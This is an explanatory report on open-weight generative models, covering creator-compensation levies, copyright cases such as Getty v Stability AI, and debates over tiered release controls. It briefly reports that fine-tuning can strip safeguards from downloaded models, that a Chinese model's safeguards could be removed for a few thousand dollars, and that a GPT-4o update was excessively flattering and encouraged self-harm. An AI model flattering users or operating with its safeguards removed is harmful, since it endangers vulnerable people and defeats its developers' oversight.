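# The practical limits of enforcing creator compensation and strict controls on open generative models

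## What open generative models are and where the law can reach them

A generative model is a computer program that produces new text, images, sound or video using patterns learned from existing examples. Some companies keep their models on their own servers and let customers use these proprietary models through an app or a programming interface. Other developers publish open-weight models, which are files that anyone can download, copy, alter and run in private.

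Open-weight models complicate two proposals for regulating generative AI. The first, universal compensation, is a legal duty to pay all creators whose works developers use to train generative models, including those who never made a deal with an AI company. The second, strict controls, is a set of rules that ban, license or set conditions on the release, hosting or use of the models. Both require an identifiable party to comply, but that party changes as a model passes from its developer to a hosting site, then to the people who modify it and the people who run it at home.

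### Weights, training and fine-tuning

Current generative models are neural networks, which consist of layers of small processing units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. During training, software feeds the network examples, measures the error in its output and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. The network learns what a cat looks like from these examples, without an engineer having to describe one. The finished weights hold what the network has learned, so anyone with the file that contains them can run the model.

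Training a model from scratch is expensive. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading general-purpose system at hundreds of millions of dollars. Image models can be much smaller. Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), which the British company Stability AI released in 2023, has 2.6 billion weights in its main network. The paper *SDXL* (Podell, English and colleagues, 2023) describes a first training stage of 600,000 steps with 2,048 images each, or about 1.2 billion viewings of small pictures, followed by further stages at higher resolution. The trained model is a single file of 6.94 gigabytes on Stability AI's *stable-diffusion-xl-base-1.0* page at the hosting site Hugging Face, and an ordinary home computer can store it easily.

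Fine-tuning is further training that changes a finished model's behaviour at a small fraction of the original cost. A popular method uses a low-rank adapter, often called a LoRA. Suppose one layer of the model is a table of 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, or a million weights. Training leaves that table unchanged and produces two smaller ones, for example 1,000 by 8 and 8 by 1,000. The software multiplies these together to get a correction the same size as the original table, then adds the two. This means setting 16,000 numbers in training instead of a million. People can export the adapter and share it, as a tutorial from the cloud company DigitalOcean explains, and anyone who has the base model can attach it.

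In practice, an adapter can be far smaller than the model it modifies. *TintinIA*, an adapter offered on Hugging Face by the user Pclanglais, makes SDXL draw the comic-book reporter Tintin. Its file is 23.4 megabytes, about one three-hundredth the size of the SDXL file.

Compression shrinks a model by storing each weight less precisely. Going from 16 bits per weight to 8 halves the file size and lets weaker hardware run the model, usually with some loss of quality. *sdxl-fp8*, another Hugging Face repository, is an 8-bit version of SDXL. A model made by altering, merging or compressing other models is called a derivative model, and its maker needs no help from the original developer.

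### A request and a download

A prompt typed into a proprietary service goes to a company, whereas a downloaded model is a program that runs on hardware the user owns or rents.

| | Request to a proprietary model | Downloaded open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Who sees the prompt | The user and the provider | The user; the developer sees nothing |
| Who can refuse it | The provider, through the model's training, filters and account bans | No outside party; the user can switch off filters and train away refusals |
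| Who can withdraw the model | The provider, for every customer at once | Nobody; a host can delete its own copy, and the others keep working |

OpenAI provides an example of both cases in the last row. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, and outside evaluators found the new version excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, which is an open-weight model. When *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compared the two cases, people were downloading gpt-oss-120b from Hugging Face more than three million times a month.

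The difference lies in how people reach a model, since the same model can be offered both as a download and as a hosted service. Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion, the family to which SDXL belongs, and also ran a web application called DreamStudio that used them. Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann report in *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation*, a study of copyright along the AI supply chain, that most people used the model through a system of that kind. Stability AI could refuse service to a DreamStudio customer, but it had no such control over someone who had downloaded the weights.

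Most downloadable models are not open source, although people often call them all that. A fully open-source model comes with its weights, training code and data, under terms that let anyone use, study, change and share it for any purpose, though specialists still disagree about exactly which parts a developer must publish. Most developers release much less. Bengio and colleagues point out that Meta's Llama models carry restrictive licences and come without their training code. Stability AI published SDXL's code and weights, but Podell and colleagues identify the training pictures only as "an internal dataset". *Untangling AI Openness*, by Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, divides an AI system into eight components, including data, weights, computing hardware and operating records, each of which can be more or less open. Strict controls are hard to enforce on a model whose weights are public,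 and creators seeking compensation have difficulty showing that they have a claim when the training data are unpublished.

### From a comic panel to a published picture

*Running a Tintin model locally on your laptop might just transform copyright* (Jenkins, 2026), a post on the copyright blog IPKat, describes Hugging Face pages where fine-tuned versions of SDXL generate pictures in the style of Tintin. The same pages list Qwen models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, for arranging the pictures into sequences and writing the dialogue. Jenkins does not single out one model, but TintinIA fits the description, and its history involves most of the parties a law might address.

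Making an open image model starts with training a base model on captioned pictures, which developers mostly gather from the web. According to TechnoLlama's *Getty Images v Stability AI*, an account of a court case over Stable Diffusion, Stability AI trained SDXL on parts of LAION-5B, a public dataset of captions and web addresses. Developers who use the dataset have to fetch the pictures from the sites that host them. A law could apply to the organisation that compiled the dataset and to the websites that let automated programs collect their pictures. But action against a dataset can come too late to keep models trained on it out of circulation. Hugging Face and other hosts removed LAION-5B after researchers found that some of its links led to images of child sexual abuse, but SDXL was already in circulation by then.

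The developer is the easiest party to find. Stability AI has an address and a bank account, and rightholders have sued it on both sides of the Atlantic. Evox Productions, a car photography firm, has sued Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt in a California federal court, alleging that they trained image generators on at least 100,000 of its photos without permission (Law360, *Stability And Runway Trained AI On 100K Car Pics, Suit Says*).

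When the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in London, it faced the obstacle that the training had probably taken place in the United States. Part of its case therefore relied on secondary infringement, which covers importing or distributing infringing copies rather than making them. Paul Weiss' *Getty Images v Stability AI*, a law firm's summary, says the judge considered that offering the model's weights for download in the United Kingdom, where people then downloaded them, amounted to importation. But the High Court ruled in November 2025 that the weights were not an infringing copy. The judge called them "purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt" (quoted in Wiggin, 2025).

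That ruling may not last, because Getty took its claim to the Court of Appeal in November 2026, as Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* explains. If Getty wins, British law could, on this legal theory, apply to the open release but not to the hosted service. Taylor Wessing (2026), another law firm, observes that the weights enter the country only with the downloadable version. The web version runs on servers abroad and would presumably not infringe.

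The law can reach hosts as well as developers. Hugging Face stores SDXL and thousands of models derived from it, and a law can require it to remove a file, identify the uploader or check files before hosting them. But files are copied to other accounts and sites. Weights' *stable-diffusion-xl-base-1.0* is a copy of the SDXL repository under another Hugging Face account, and *stable diffusion xl base 1.0* is a copy on a different hosting service. A determined person can get a removed model elsewhere, but removal by a large host still makes it harder to find, which Bengio and colleagues regard as a significant barrier to casual misuse.

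The maker of the derivative model is a separate party, and often an individual. Pclanglais uploaded the adapter, *TintinIA*, on 5 September 2023. It was trained on 125 panels from the Tintin comics and can draw Tintin, his dog Snowy and, less well, Captain Haddock. Its licence forbids commercial use, and its page recommends making memes and parodies. A rightholder could pursue Pclanglais for copying the panels, without involving Stability AI.

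Even this step can involve more than one person. saurabhswami's *Tintincomicslora*, on Hugging Face, is a different Tintin adapter that relies on 30 images and a base model from another developer, Black Forest Labs. Its page lists a model on Civitai, a rival host, as the source, so the person who trained the adapter may not be the person who posted it on Hugging Face. The Hugging Face copy carries the MIT licence, which permits commercial use. Casper and colleagues note that open-weight models are often modified and redistributed many times, sometimes in several countries, which makes it harder to settle who is responsible for a harm.

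Then somebody downloads the base model and the adapter and asks for a picture of Tintin on the moon. The user is the only party to this step. They pay no fee per request and, as Jenkins notes, share no data with an AI company. The refusals and keyword filters of a hosted service are probably gone too. Running a model locally doesn't require specialized equipment, even for language models. In November 2026, the programmer Simon Willison wrote about running Qwen 3.8 27B, a model with 27 billion weights, on a laptop. A law can apply to local users, but authorities have to find them before they can enforce it.

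If the picture stays on the laptop, the chain ends there. If the user posts it or prints it on a T-shirt, it becomes visible, and copyright law can reach familiar parties: the publisher of the picture, the shop and the social network. In the European Union, Article 17 of the 2019 copyright directive gives large content-sharing platforms duties of their own, and Jenkins expects disputes about whether similar principles should extend to sites like Hugging Face. Tintin's rightholders would probably join such a dispute. IPKat's *The misadventures of Tintin* (2024), a post on a Paris appeal ruling about parody and artistic freedom, describes how fiercely the company Tintinimaginatio and Mrs Rodwell defend Hergé's legacy. Those two defences matter here too, because a drawing from TintinIA may be a lawful parody.

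With a proprietary model, the law might reach one more party, the company that runs the model. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that an adviser to the EU's highest court has suggested Google could be liable when its Gemini model gives answers that infringe copyright. Google generates those answers on its own machines. When a person runs TintinIA at home, no company is generating the answers.

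### Rules on training, release and use

Three kinds of rule can apply at different points in this chain. Rules on training govern which works a developer may copy, what it must disclose about them and what it owes for them. Universal compensation falls mainly under these rules because training creates the debt, although some payment schemes would collect the money further down the chain. Relatively few people have to comply, since training a large model takes a great deal of hardware. Fine-tuning widens that group somewhat because it can be done on a much smaller scale. Pclanglais also trained on copyrighted works, but with only 125 comic panels and a small file.

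Rules on release govern whether a developer may publish weights, and on what conditions it or a host may distribute them. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required safety certifications and imposed continuing duties after release. Nobel and colleagues argue that the most advanced open-weight models could not have met those terms, because a developer cannot patch or monitor copies it no longer holds. Such a rule needs to take effect before the weights are uploaded. If applied to SDXL today, it could remove the model from the main hosts but not from the computers of people who already have it.

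Rules on use govern what people may generate with a model and what they may do with the result. Many predate generative AI. For example, a ban on selling unauthorised Tintin posters applies whether the seller drew the poster by hand or typed a prompt. Strict controls add new rules on both use and release, and they may apply to anyone with a suitable computer.

Enforcing any of these rules against open-weight models has three practical limits. It is hard to see what people do with a model after they download it. Users who find one system restricted or too expensive can switch to another. Regulators, companies or creators have to pay for enforcement. The following sections test how far each limit holds.

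## The case for paying every creator

Developers train generative models on the work of a vast number of people, and the models can then produce work that competes with theirs. Supporters of universal compensation think these people are therefore owed payment. In *Win-Win*, the copyright scholar Senftleben (2025) argues that a generative system can imitate human writing and art only because it first analysed human works, so the people who made those works should get a share when the system takes over their market.

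Law professors Pasquale and Sun (2024) use books as an example in *Consent and Compensation*. Companies including Meta and Bloomberg trained models on Books3, a dataset of nearly 200,000 copyrighted e-books. More than 15,000 writers have since signed a letter demanding consent, credit and fair pay from AI companies, and 90% of authors in one survey thought they should be paid when their work is used for training. Pasquale and Sun base their case for compensation partly on unjust enrichment, the legal principle that nobody should keep a benefit gained unfairly at another person's expense.

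In the Max Planck Society's *How journalism can survive in the age of AI*, the legal scholar Josef Drexl gives a reason for payment that does not depend on copying: AI output can substitute for human work. Copyright protects authors against people who copy their works, but it allows anyone to make something new that does the same job. An AI-written news article may displace a journalist without sharing a sentence with any earlier report. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled against OpenAI because its model had stored song lyrics in a way that let users retrieve them. Drexl thinks the ruling obscures the main problem of substitution, since models memorise relatively few works and developers try to prevent it.

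One economic argument for paying creators is that it encourages them to make new work. A European Parliament study (2025) treats copyright as a way to encourage future creation, not to protect income from old works. It cites evidence that creators produce less after they learn that developers have trained on their works. A decline in new work would also hurt AI companies, because models trained too heavily on AI-generated material make more and more errors. This argument supports paying people to keep creating, which is a narrower aim than paying everyone whose work is already in a dataset.

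### Why voluntary deals leave most creators out

AI companies pay for some material. *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026), a proposal from the European think tank Open Future, points out that most of these deals are between the largest developers and the largest rightholders. Individual creators and small publishers get nothing from them, and smaller AI companies cannot get the same licences. A photographer with a few hundred pictures online is unlikely to earn enough from a licence to cover the cost of negotiating it.

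European law already lets creators bargain as a group. In Open Future's *Copyright, AI, and the Limits of Voluntary Licensing* (2026), Paul Keller blames the lack of large collective deals on unequal bargaining power. A developer has little reason to pay for public material if training on it carries little legal risk.

Some opponents of compulsory payment agree that a licensing market cannot reach every creator. The copyright scholar Sag (2026), in *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight*, accepts that collective licensing can handle millions of rights, as the American music society ASCAP does, but argues that it will not work for billions. Sag concludes that training should generally be lawful without a licence. Supporters of a levy also start from this limit, but conclude that the law should require central collection of payments.

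Even a generous voluntary deal may pay creators very little. The developers of GPT-NL, a Dutch language model, promise rightholders 50% of its licence revenue. But the model has so far done poorly on benchmarks, according to Wolters Kluwer's blog post *GPT-NL respects copyright*, so that share may amount to almost nothing. A levy on all commercial models would make creators' income depend less on the success of any one model.

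### Why current law does not pay everyone

Creators can demand payment under copyright law only if developers need their permission. In the United States, that depends on fair use, which allows some copying without permission. Courts weigh factors such as the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original. Federal judges in California sided with the developers on training in *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, although Anthropic later settled separate claims over pirated books.

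The judge in *Kadrey* also raised the theory of market dilution, under which AI output could harm authors by flooding the market with competing works, even if none copies a particular book. This is close to Drexl's concern about substitution. On 1 September 2026, the US Department of Justice rejected the theory in the New York litigation against OpenAI. It did so in a statement of interest, which sets out the government's position in a private lawsuit. According to Sag's summary, the department defended competition and argued that a new novel or article does not infringe copyright merely because it competes for the same readers. Drexl agrees that copyright allows such competition, and therefore wants a new right to payment.

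The department's lawyers also told the court that paid licensing would "put U.S. AI companies at a competitive disadvantage" (quoted in Albanese, 2026, *U.S. Department of Justice Files Legal Brief*). The judge does not have to follow their view. Fischer and Flynn (2026), in *Scoop*, report that the filing surprised the Copyright Office, and that the lawyers called licensing cumbersome but took no position on whether a licensing regime is feasible. The lawyers also left open whether a model's output might infringe.

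American law on AI training is unsettled. On 29 September 2026 a federal appeals court ruled against ROSS Intelligence, which had used Westlaw's case summaries to train a competing legal search tool. The court distinguished that tool from generative AI, according to The Rio Times in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (November 2026).

The European Union has an opt-out system. Article 4 of its 2019 copyright directive lets companies copy works for text and data mining, which includes AI training, unless the owner has reserved the rights in a machine-readable form. Senftleben explains that the AI Act applies this rule to any system on the EU market, wherever it was trained, and requires developers to disclose information about their training material. An owner who opts out can try to negotiate a fee, but one who does nothing has no right to payment.

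Opting out is also hard in practice. An illustrator can put a notice on a personal website but not on every copy that other people post. Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of the French AI company Mistral, wrote in the Financial Times that works "continue to spread uncontrollably online" (quoted in ITPro's *Mistral CEO calls for AI cultural levy*).

India's courts have made only a provisional ruling. The news agency ANI sued OpenAI for training on its articles and asked the Delhi High Court for an interim injunction, which would have applied until the case ended. Justice Amit Bansal refused on 24 July 2026. According to Thyagarajan's *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users*, the judge held prima facie (on a first assessment) that the training fell within Section 52(1)(a) of the Copyright Act, the fair dealing exception, which allows certain uses without permission.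 The judge also thought that developers could not afford to build a language model if they needed licences from multiple sources, and that an injunction would harm Indian developers and ChatGPT's millions of Indian users.

Srinivas and Vinu (2026), in *Not Memory, Just Retrieval*, call this interim order the first Indian decision on whether training a language model infringes copyright. But the order doesn't end ANI's lawsuit or establish that developers never need a licence. *No news content for AI-training without licences* (2026), an opinion piece in Hindustan Times, warns developers not to misread it as permission to violate copyright.

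### How the payment schemes would work

In December 2025, an Indian government committee published a working paper called *One Nation, One License, One Payment*. It proposed a statutory licence, which is permission given by law in return for a set payment. The scheme has five steps:

1. The law gives AI developers permission to train on every copyrighted work to which they have lawful access. Owners cannot opt out.
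2. A committee appointed by the government sets the royalty rate.
3. Developers pay that percentage of their global revenue.
4. A new non-profit body, the Copyright Remuneration Collective for AI Training, collects the money.
5. The collective distributes it to rightholders who have registered their works, including those who do not belong to a collecting society.

The Indian law professor Scaria criticises the paper for leaving "lawful access" unclear. For example, the paper does not settle whether a developer who subscribes to a database of law journals may train on the articles if the subscription allows downloads only for personal reading. Yet developers would bear the main burden of proving compliance. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2026), a technology trade group that opposes the scheme, says the licence could also apply to models that already exist.

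In March 2026, Mensch proposed a levy on the revenue of all commercial providers of AI models in Europe, including American and Chinese companies. The money would go to a central European fund that invests in new content and supports the cultural sector. In return, providers would be protected from liability for training on material accessible online. They could still sign licences for other uses, such as access to a newspaper's latest articles. ITPro notes that the fund would not pay individual creators for their work, so the levy falls short of universal compensation.

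Reports disagree about the rate. ITdaily's *Mistral advocates for ‘content tax’ on AI companies* notes that Mensch's article gives no percentage. Audrey Herblin-Stoop, Mistral's head of external affairs, told the news agency AFP that the company was suggesting 1.0 to 1.5%. Tech.eu's *AI model giants should pay a levy to operate in Europe* repeats another report's figure of 1 to 5%, then unconfirmed by Mistral, and *Mistral Proposes a Fund for Culture* (Torregano, 2026) gives 3 to 5%. The lowest range is the most reliable because it comes from a named Mistral executive. A company with €100 million in relevant revenue would pay €1 million at 1%, or €5 million at 5%.

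Open Future published a more detailed plan on 10 November 2026. A company that offered commercial access in the EU to a model trained at least partly on publicly available content would pay a percentage of its EU revenue from that access, regardless of where it was based or had trained the model. Releasing a model under an open-source licence would not trigger payment, but selling access to it would.

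The money would go into a single EU fund. Collecting societies would distribute most of it to creators and other rightholders, with a guaranteed share for authors and performers. A fixed share would go to libraries, archives, museums, public broadcasters and open knowledge projects. Creators could not waive their claim, so a publisher could not make them sign it away. Creators would lose the right to opt out of training on public content, but they could keep a work outside the scheme by putting it behind a paywall or another access control.

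This plan develops an idea from Keller's *Beyond AI and copyright* (2025). The earlier version would also have used the levy to pay for public AI systems. Both versions collect money once a model is on the market because, according to Open Future's *Licensing, Levies, and the Limits of Copyright*, the economic value of the copying often becomes clear only then.

Senftleben also wants to charge companies when they bring a finished AI product or service to market. Developers could then train without checking opt-outs, listing their sources or paying in advance. Pasquale and Sun quote an earlier article in which Senftleben favoured a lump-sum levy based on AI output and its capacity to replace human work.

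Drexl's levy would apply to commercial providers and operators of generative AI. Collecting societies would distribute the money by adding a percentage to what they had paid each author over the last five years. At 10%, for example, a novelist who had received €1,000 in that period would get another €100. No one would need to prove that a developer had trained on the novels. For journalism, Drexl suggests a separate levy on citizens, similar to Germany's broadcasting fee. Voters would choose each year which press publishers received the money. To be eligible, publishers would have to meet quality standards and spend a minimum share of their costs on paying journalists.

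Pasquale and Sun combine a levy with a limited right to refuse. An owner who could document that a model's output infringed their copyright could tell the provider to remove the work from its databases. The provider would have to comply or explain why it disagreed, for instance because it considered the output fair use, and would face civil penalties if it did not respond in good faith. This would cost authors less than an American copyright suit, which averages $278,000 from pretrial through appeal. Owners who did not opt out would receive a share of the levy if a provider had used their works without a licence.

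| Scheme | What triggers payment | Who pays | Base | Can owners refuse? | Who receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indian committee | Earning revenue after training on copyrighted works | AI developers | Global revenue | No | Rightholders who register their works |
| Mensch | Offering AI models commercially in Europe | All commercial providers, including foreign ones | Revenue, at 1.0–1.5% according to Mistral | Not for training on material accessible online | A fund for new content and culture |
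| Open Future | Supplying model access commercially in the EU | The supplier | EU revenue from model access | Only by restricting access to the work | Creators, other rightholders and stewards of public content |
| Senftleben | Bringing an AI product or service to market | Companies that offer it | Lump-sum levy | No | Authors |
| Drexl | Providing or operating generative AI commercially | Providers and operators | Levy with no link to particular works | Refusal would not affect payment | Authors, through collecting societies |
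| Pasquale and Sun | Using works without a licence | AI providers, possibly the largest first | A fixed sum or a share of revenue | Yes, after documenting infringement | Owners of the works who have not opted out |

### Is it a tax on innovation?

CCIA compares India's scheme to a tax on digital services that would fall mainly on American companies. It objects that developers would pay a share of their global revenue no matter how little Indian material they used. Paying owners by the number of works they registered could also encourage people to produce junk to collect royalties. And charging for models already trained might conflict with a 2014 Indian Supreme Court decision on the fairness of retroactive charges.

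Scaria raises a more basic legal objection. A radio station benefits from a statutory licence because playing a song without permission infringes copyright. If training does not infringe copyright, developers do not need a licence, and making them pay for one is effectively a tax. The Delhi ruling strengthens this objection, though only provisionally. Scaria would prefer an openly declared AI tax that benefits all of society, and also faults the Indian committee for providing no empirical evidence that generative AI will lead people to create fewer works.

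Supporters of a levy can accept much of this. The right to compensation that Drexl proposes does not depend on infringement, and developers of high-quality models depend on human work whether or not copyright law makes them pay for it. Mensch wants a levy in exchange for legal certainty, even though his company, Mistral, would have to pay it. Mistral also has a commercial interest in the plan, because its foreign competitors would have to pay as well.

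A single payment to a central fund would also spare developers from negotiating with multiple owners, the problem that worried the Delhi judge. A levy of 1 to 1.5% seems unlikely to stop a successful company from offering a model. But global revenue is a poor base for the levy, because other countries could copy the scheme. If 50 countries each took 1% of a developer's global revenue, the developer would lose half of it. Open Future's plan avoids this by charging only on EU revenue.

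### The right to refuse

Some creators do not want developers to use their work at any price. Wolters Kluwer's *Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training* warns that statutory licensing schemes would leave authors with a claim to money but no say over whether to license their work. The schemes may also conflict with the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty. Its three-step test allows exceptions only in special cases that do not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work or unreasonably harm the author's interests. A licence for virtually every work that can go into a dataset may be too broad to count as a special case.

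One reply is that a right to refuse harms everyone else. Pasquale and Sun worry that if the New York Times opted out, less reliable outlets might fill the gap in the training data. A study quoted by PYMNTS ranks copyright exceptions that let creators opt out but don't pay them as the worst policy, because they reduce the supply of existing data without funding new work. EU law now provides roughly this kind of exception.

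Open Future answers that owners could still control access to their works. This would suit a newspaper with subscribers better than an illustrator who finds clients by showing pictures publicly. Pasquale and Sun's plan offers more control, but authors could opt out only after documenting infringement. Neither plan would satisfy someone who objects to AI training as such. Letting everyone refuse in advance would bring back the problem of enforcing refusals on copies scattered across the web.

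### Paying people whose work nobody copied

A levy would also charge AI companies that trained mainly on unprotected material, and the money might not reach the creators whose works they used. The law firm Morais Leitão compares it to the charge on printers in countries with private copying levies, which buyers pay whether or not they copy protected works.

Drexl would deliberately pay authors whose works no developer had used, because they too face competition from AI. Whether this is reasonable depends on the purpose of the payment. If it compensates for copying, someone has to establish which works a developer copied, and paying for any others is a mistake. If it compensates for lost business, Drexl's approach makes sense, although it assumes past payments from collecting societies are a good guide to future losses. They may not be for a young artist who has yet to receive any. A fund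 that mainly aims to keep people creating, like Mensch's, could ignore past works.

Scaria expects large music labels and publishers to receive most of the benefit from India's scheme. Open Future's *India proposes “One Nation One License One Payment”* (2025) criticises the scheme because the money would go only to rightholders and not to others who contribute to public knowledge.

The payments could also be very small. Pasquale and Sun respond that if OpenAI paid a one-time levy of $5 million and a central authority divided it equally among the nearly 200,000 books in Books3, each book would earn at least $25. A $50 million levy on Microsoft would provide $250 per book and take less than a thousandth of the company's 2023 net income. An annual levy on the whole industry would raise more. But their example includes only books, and a fund for every writer, musician and photographer would divide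 the money among far more works. Pasquale and Sun argue that even a levy with no fair method of distribution would be worthwhile, because it would take money away from companies that had used works without consent. That is a reason to make AI companies pay, but creators might still not earn a meaningful income.

### Where the proposals stand

None of these schemes is law as of December 2026. India's committee said it would publish a second working paper by February but had not prepared one by 4 October, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026). The government has not turned the committee's first proposal into legislation, and ANI's case continues.

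The European Parliament adopted a non-binding report on 10 March 2026 that called for fair remuneration, including for past use. The report favoured voluntary collective licences and a right for owners to exclude their works, and it opposed letting AI companies buy a global training licence for a flat-rate payment. Mensch proposed Mistral's levy later that month. Torregano reports that Sacem, a French music collecting society, cautiously welcomed the levy, while producers preferred voluntary licences.

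From 13 May to 25 June, the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, then asked for evidence on possible changes to copyright law. Agence Europe's *European Commission explores targeted changes to EU rules* describes the aims as better pay for creators and easier access to protected works for AI companies. The Commission also planned an external study and a survey, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission launches copyright consultation focused on AI*. Open Future submitted its November plan to a further, targeted consultation, but still has to settle how to divide the fund and where to draw the line for open models. The plans from Senftleben, Drexl, and Pasquale and Sun remain academic proposals.

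The British government dropped an opt-out system as its preferred option in March 2026 but has not announced a replacement. The chair of the parliamentary committee for culture and media asked in a letter of 13 October which minister was now responsible for the issue (House of Commons, *AI and copyright*, 2026). She also asked what the government was doing to help smaller and independent creators take part in the emerging market for collective licences.

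## The case for strict controls on open models and the case against them

Unlike these payment schemes, strict controls would stop developers from releasing some models, and even opponents of the controls accept part of the reasoning behind them. In July 2026 a group of technology companies led by the chipmaker Nvidia published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a letter defending open-weight models. The letter acknowledges that a developer loses control of weights once it releases them, and that modified versions are hard to trace. Its signatories disagree with supporters of controls about how the law should respond.

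### Why supporters want controls before release

Supporters of controls point out that nobody can recall published weights. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report from the Centre for Future Generations, argues that developers should publish the weights of advanced models only when there is credible evidence that they can control the risks.

Users who fine-tune a model can remove its safeguards on purpose or weaken them by accident. A company that fine-tunes a model on its customer emails might inadvertently make it refuse fewer dangerous requests, and Özcan and colleagues note that standard tests often miss such changes. Licence terms are also weak protection. Meta's licence prohibited military use of its open-weight models, but Chinese military users allegedly used them anyway.

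In a joint report with the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, the U.S. House Homeland Security Committee (2026) makes a similar case with more recent examples. It describes an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu that could build complete cyber exploits on its own. An American AI developer found it comparable at this task to Mythos Preview, a proprietary model deemed too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The committee estimates that removing the Zhipu model's safeguards would cost a few thousand dollars in computing. It also cites public reports that a hacker used a tool powered by a DeepSeek model to attack South Korean banks. If the hacker ran the model locally, DeepSeek could not have cut off access.

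Another argument for controls is fairness. In *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt*, Atkinson (2025) argues that developers of open models should follow the same rules as everyone else. Atkinson teaches business law at the University of Texas and used to be a lawyer for Ai2, a non-profit that publishes open models. Atkinson argues that giving a model away does not excuse copyright infringement, privacy violations or breach of contract, and that there is little evidence that open models benefit society more than proprietary ones. Atkinson would exempt only genuine non-commercial research that meets strict conditions.

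This argument also applies to compensation, because a developer copies a photographer's pictures in the same way whether it sells the resulting model or gives it away. Open Future's levy is hard to reconcile with equal treatment because it would not charge developers for an open-source release. But equal treatment doesn't by itself justify stricter rules for open models than for proprietary ones. Supporters of such rules also have to show that publishing weights creates extra risk.

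### Tiered release

Özcan and colleagues propose tiered release, in which a model's tested risks determine how openly its developer may share it, instead of allowing or banning all open releases. One rule for every model would be crude because open models vary so much. Among the ten text models downloaded most from Hugging Face in July 2025, some were about 400 times larger than others. Size is an imperfect guide to danger, but a small model for sorting emails needs less scrutiny than one that can plan a cyberattack.

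Under a tiered system, evaluators would test an advanced model for dangerous abilities, such as helping users create a pathogen, before its release. If they found no serious risk, the developer could publish the weights. Otherwise, the developer would have to restrict access unless it showed that it could reduce the risk. For example, it might offer the model only through its own servers, or only to researchers whose identity it had checked.

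The tests would also need to include attempts to remove the model's safeguards, because a model that refuses every dangerous request in the laboratory may answer them all after someone else fine-tunes it for a week. Developers would also need a common standard. Özcan and colleagues warn that one company can now publish a model with minimal testing even if another company would consider it too dangerous.

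Anthropic, which makes the proprietary Claude models, also wants testing before release. Some people have accused it of wanting to ban open-weight models to protect its business. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a July 2026 post that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He wants safety testing to be mandatory for all sufficiently capable models, open or proprietary. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons and alignment, meaning whether a model reliably behaves as its developers intend. Less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt.

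The post does not specify what should happen to a model that fails. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* suggests requiring models to pass before they can enter the market. This could stop an American cloud company from selling access to a dangerous model, but a foreign developer could still publish the weights. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to be effective, with even the Chinese government taking part, and thinks China might cooperate on preventing biological weapons because doing so is in its own interest.

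Proprietary developers would also gain commercially from scrutiny of their open competitors. Critics including David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, call this regulatory capture, meaning that large companies shape rules to keep rivals out (Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026)). The same tests would be harder for open developers to pass, because they have to make the weights themselves safe, while a proprietary developer can rely partly on filters on its servers. Supporters of strict controls would say this reflects a real difference in risk.

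### Would a leaky rule still reduce harm?

A rule on release can reduce harm even if some people evade it, just as casual misuse falls when a large host removes a model. How much the rule helps depends on how much of the harm would come from the people it fails to deter. Suppose 1,000 people would misuse a model, and a rule deters 900 of them. The rule prevents 90% of the damage if all 1,000 would have done equal amounts, but very little if the other 100 would have done nearly all of it.

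The first case may resemble the use of image models to make fake nude pictures of classmates, since many of the people who do this have no special skill or determination. The second is closer to a state-backed cyberattack or an attempt to make a biological weapon. Amodei opposes banning American businesses from using Chinese models for a similar reason: legitimate businesses are unlikely to be planning attacks.

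A rule might also delay public access to dangerous abilities. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open-weight models were 5 to 22 months behind the best proprietary ones, depending on the task. A delay of even a few months would give software companies time to find and fix flaws. It would help less against a virus designed with AI, one of the risks that most worry supporters, because Amodei expects preparing a defence to take several years at best.

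### Punishing misuse instead of publication

Opponents of controls would rather regulate what people do with a model than the model itself. A law against breaking into a bank's computers applies whichever model the hacker used, and it places no burden on a hospital that uses the same model to summarise medical notes. The signatories of the Nvidia letter want protections based on "real and demonstrated harms" instead of on an assumption that proprietary systems are safer. For example, they favour specific legal remedies against companies that unlawfully extract value from proprietary models.

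Laws against misuse are limited because authorities have to find the user first and often act only after the harm has occurred. Prosecution may be enough for forged invoices, but it is a poor remedy for harm as severe as a pandemic.

The signatories also argue that open models help people defend themselves, because if attackers use advanced AI, defenders need similar models to find weaknesses and rehearse their response. The signatories add that proprietary systems can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. Amodei doubts that access to AI necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, especially in biology, and wants rigorous testing to settle the question. The answer may depend on the danger, since a software company can distribute a patch in hours, whereas a vaccine takes much longer to develop, manufacture and deliver.

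Another objection is that restrictions would hide risks from the people trying to understand them. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains a widely used definition of open source, warns in *Openness Made All of This Possible* that if the United States restricted Chinese models, researchers elsewhere would keep studying and improving them, while American researchers and government evaluators would lose the chance to examine them. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former technology adviser to the Biden White House, told Axios that losing access to all Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research".

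A ban could exempt security research, which would answer part of this objection. But the ban might still give businesses a reason to hide which models their products contain. The House Homeland Security Committee already finds the use of these models hard to track, because companies can adapt a model, rename it and build it into other products.

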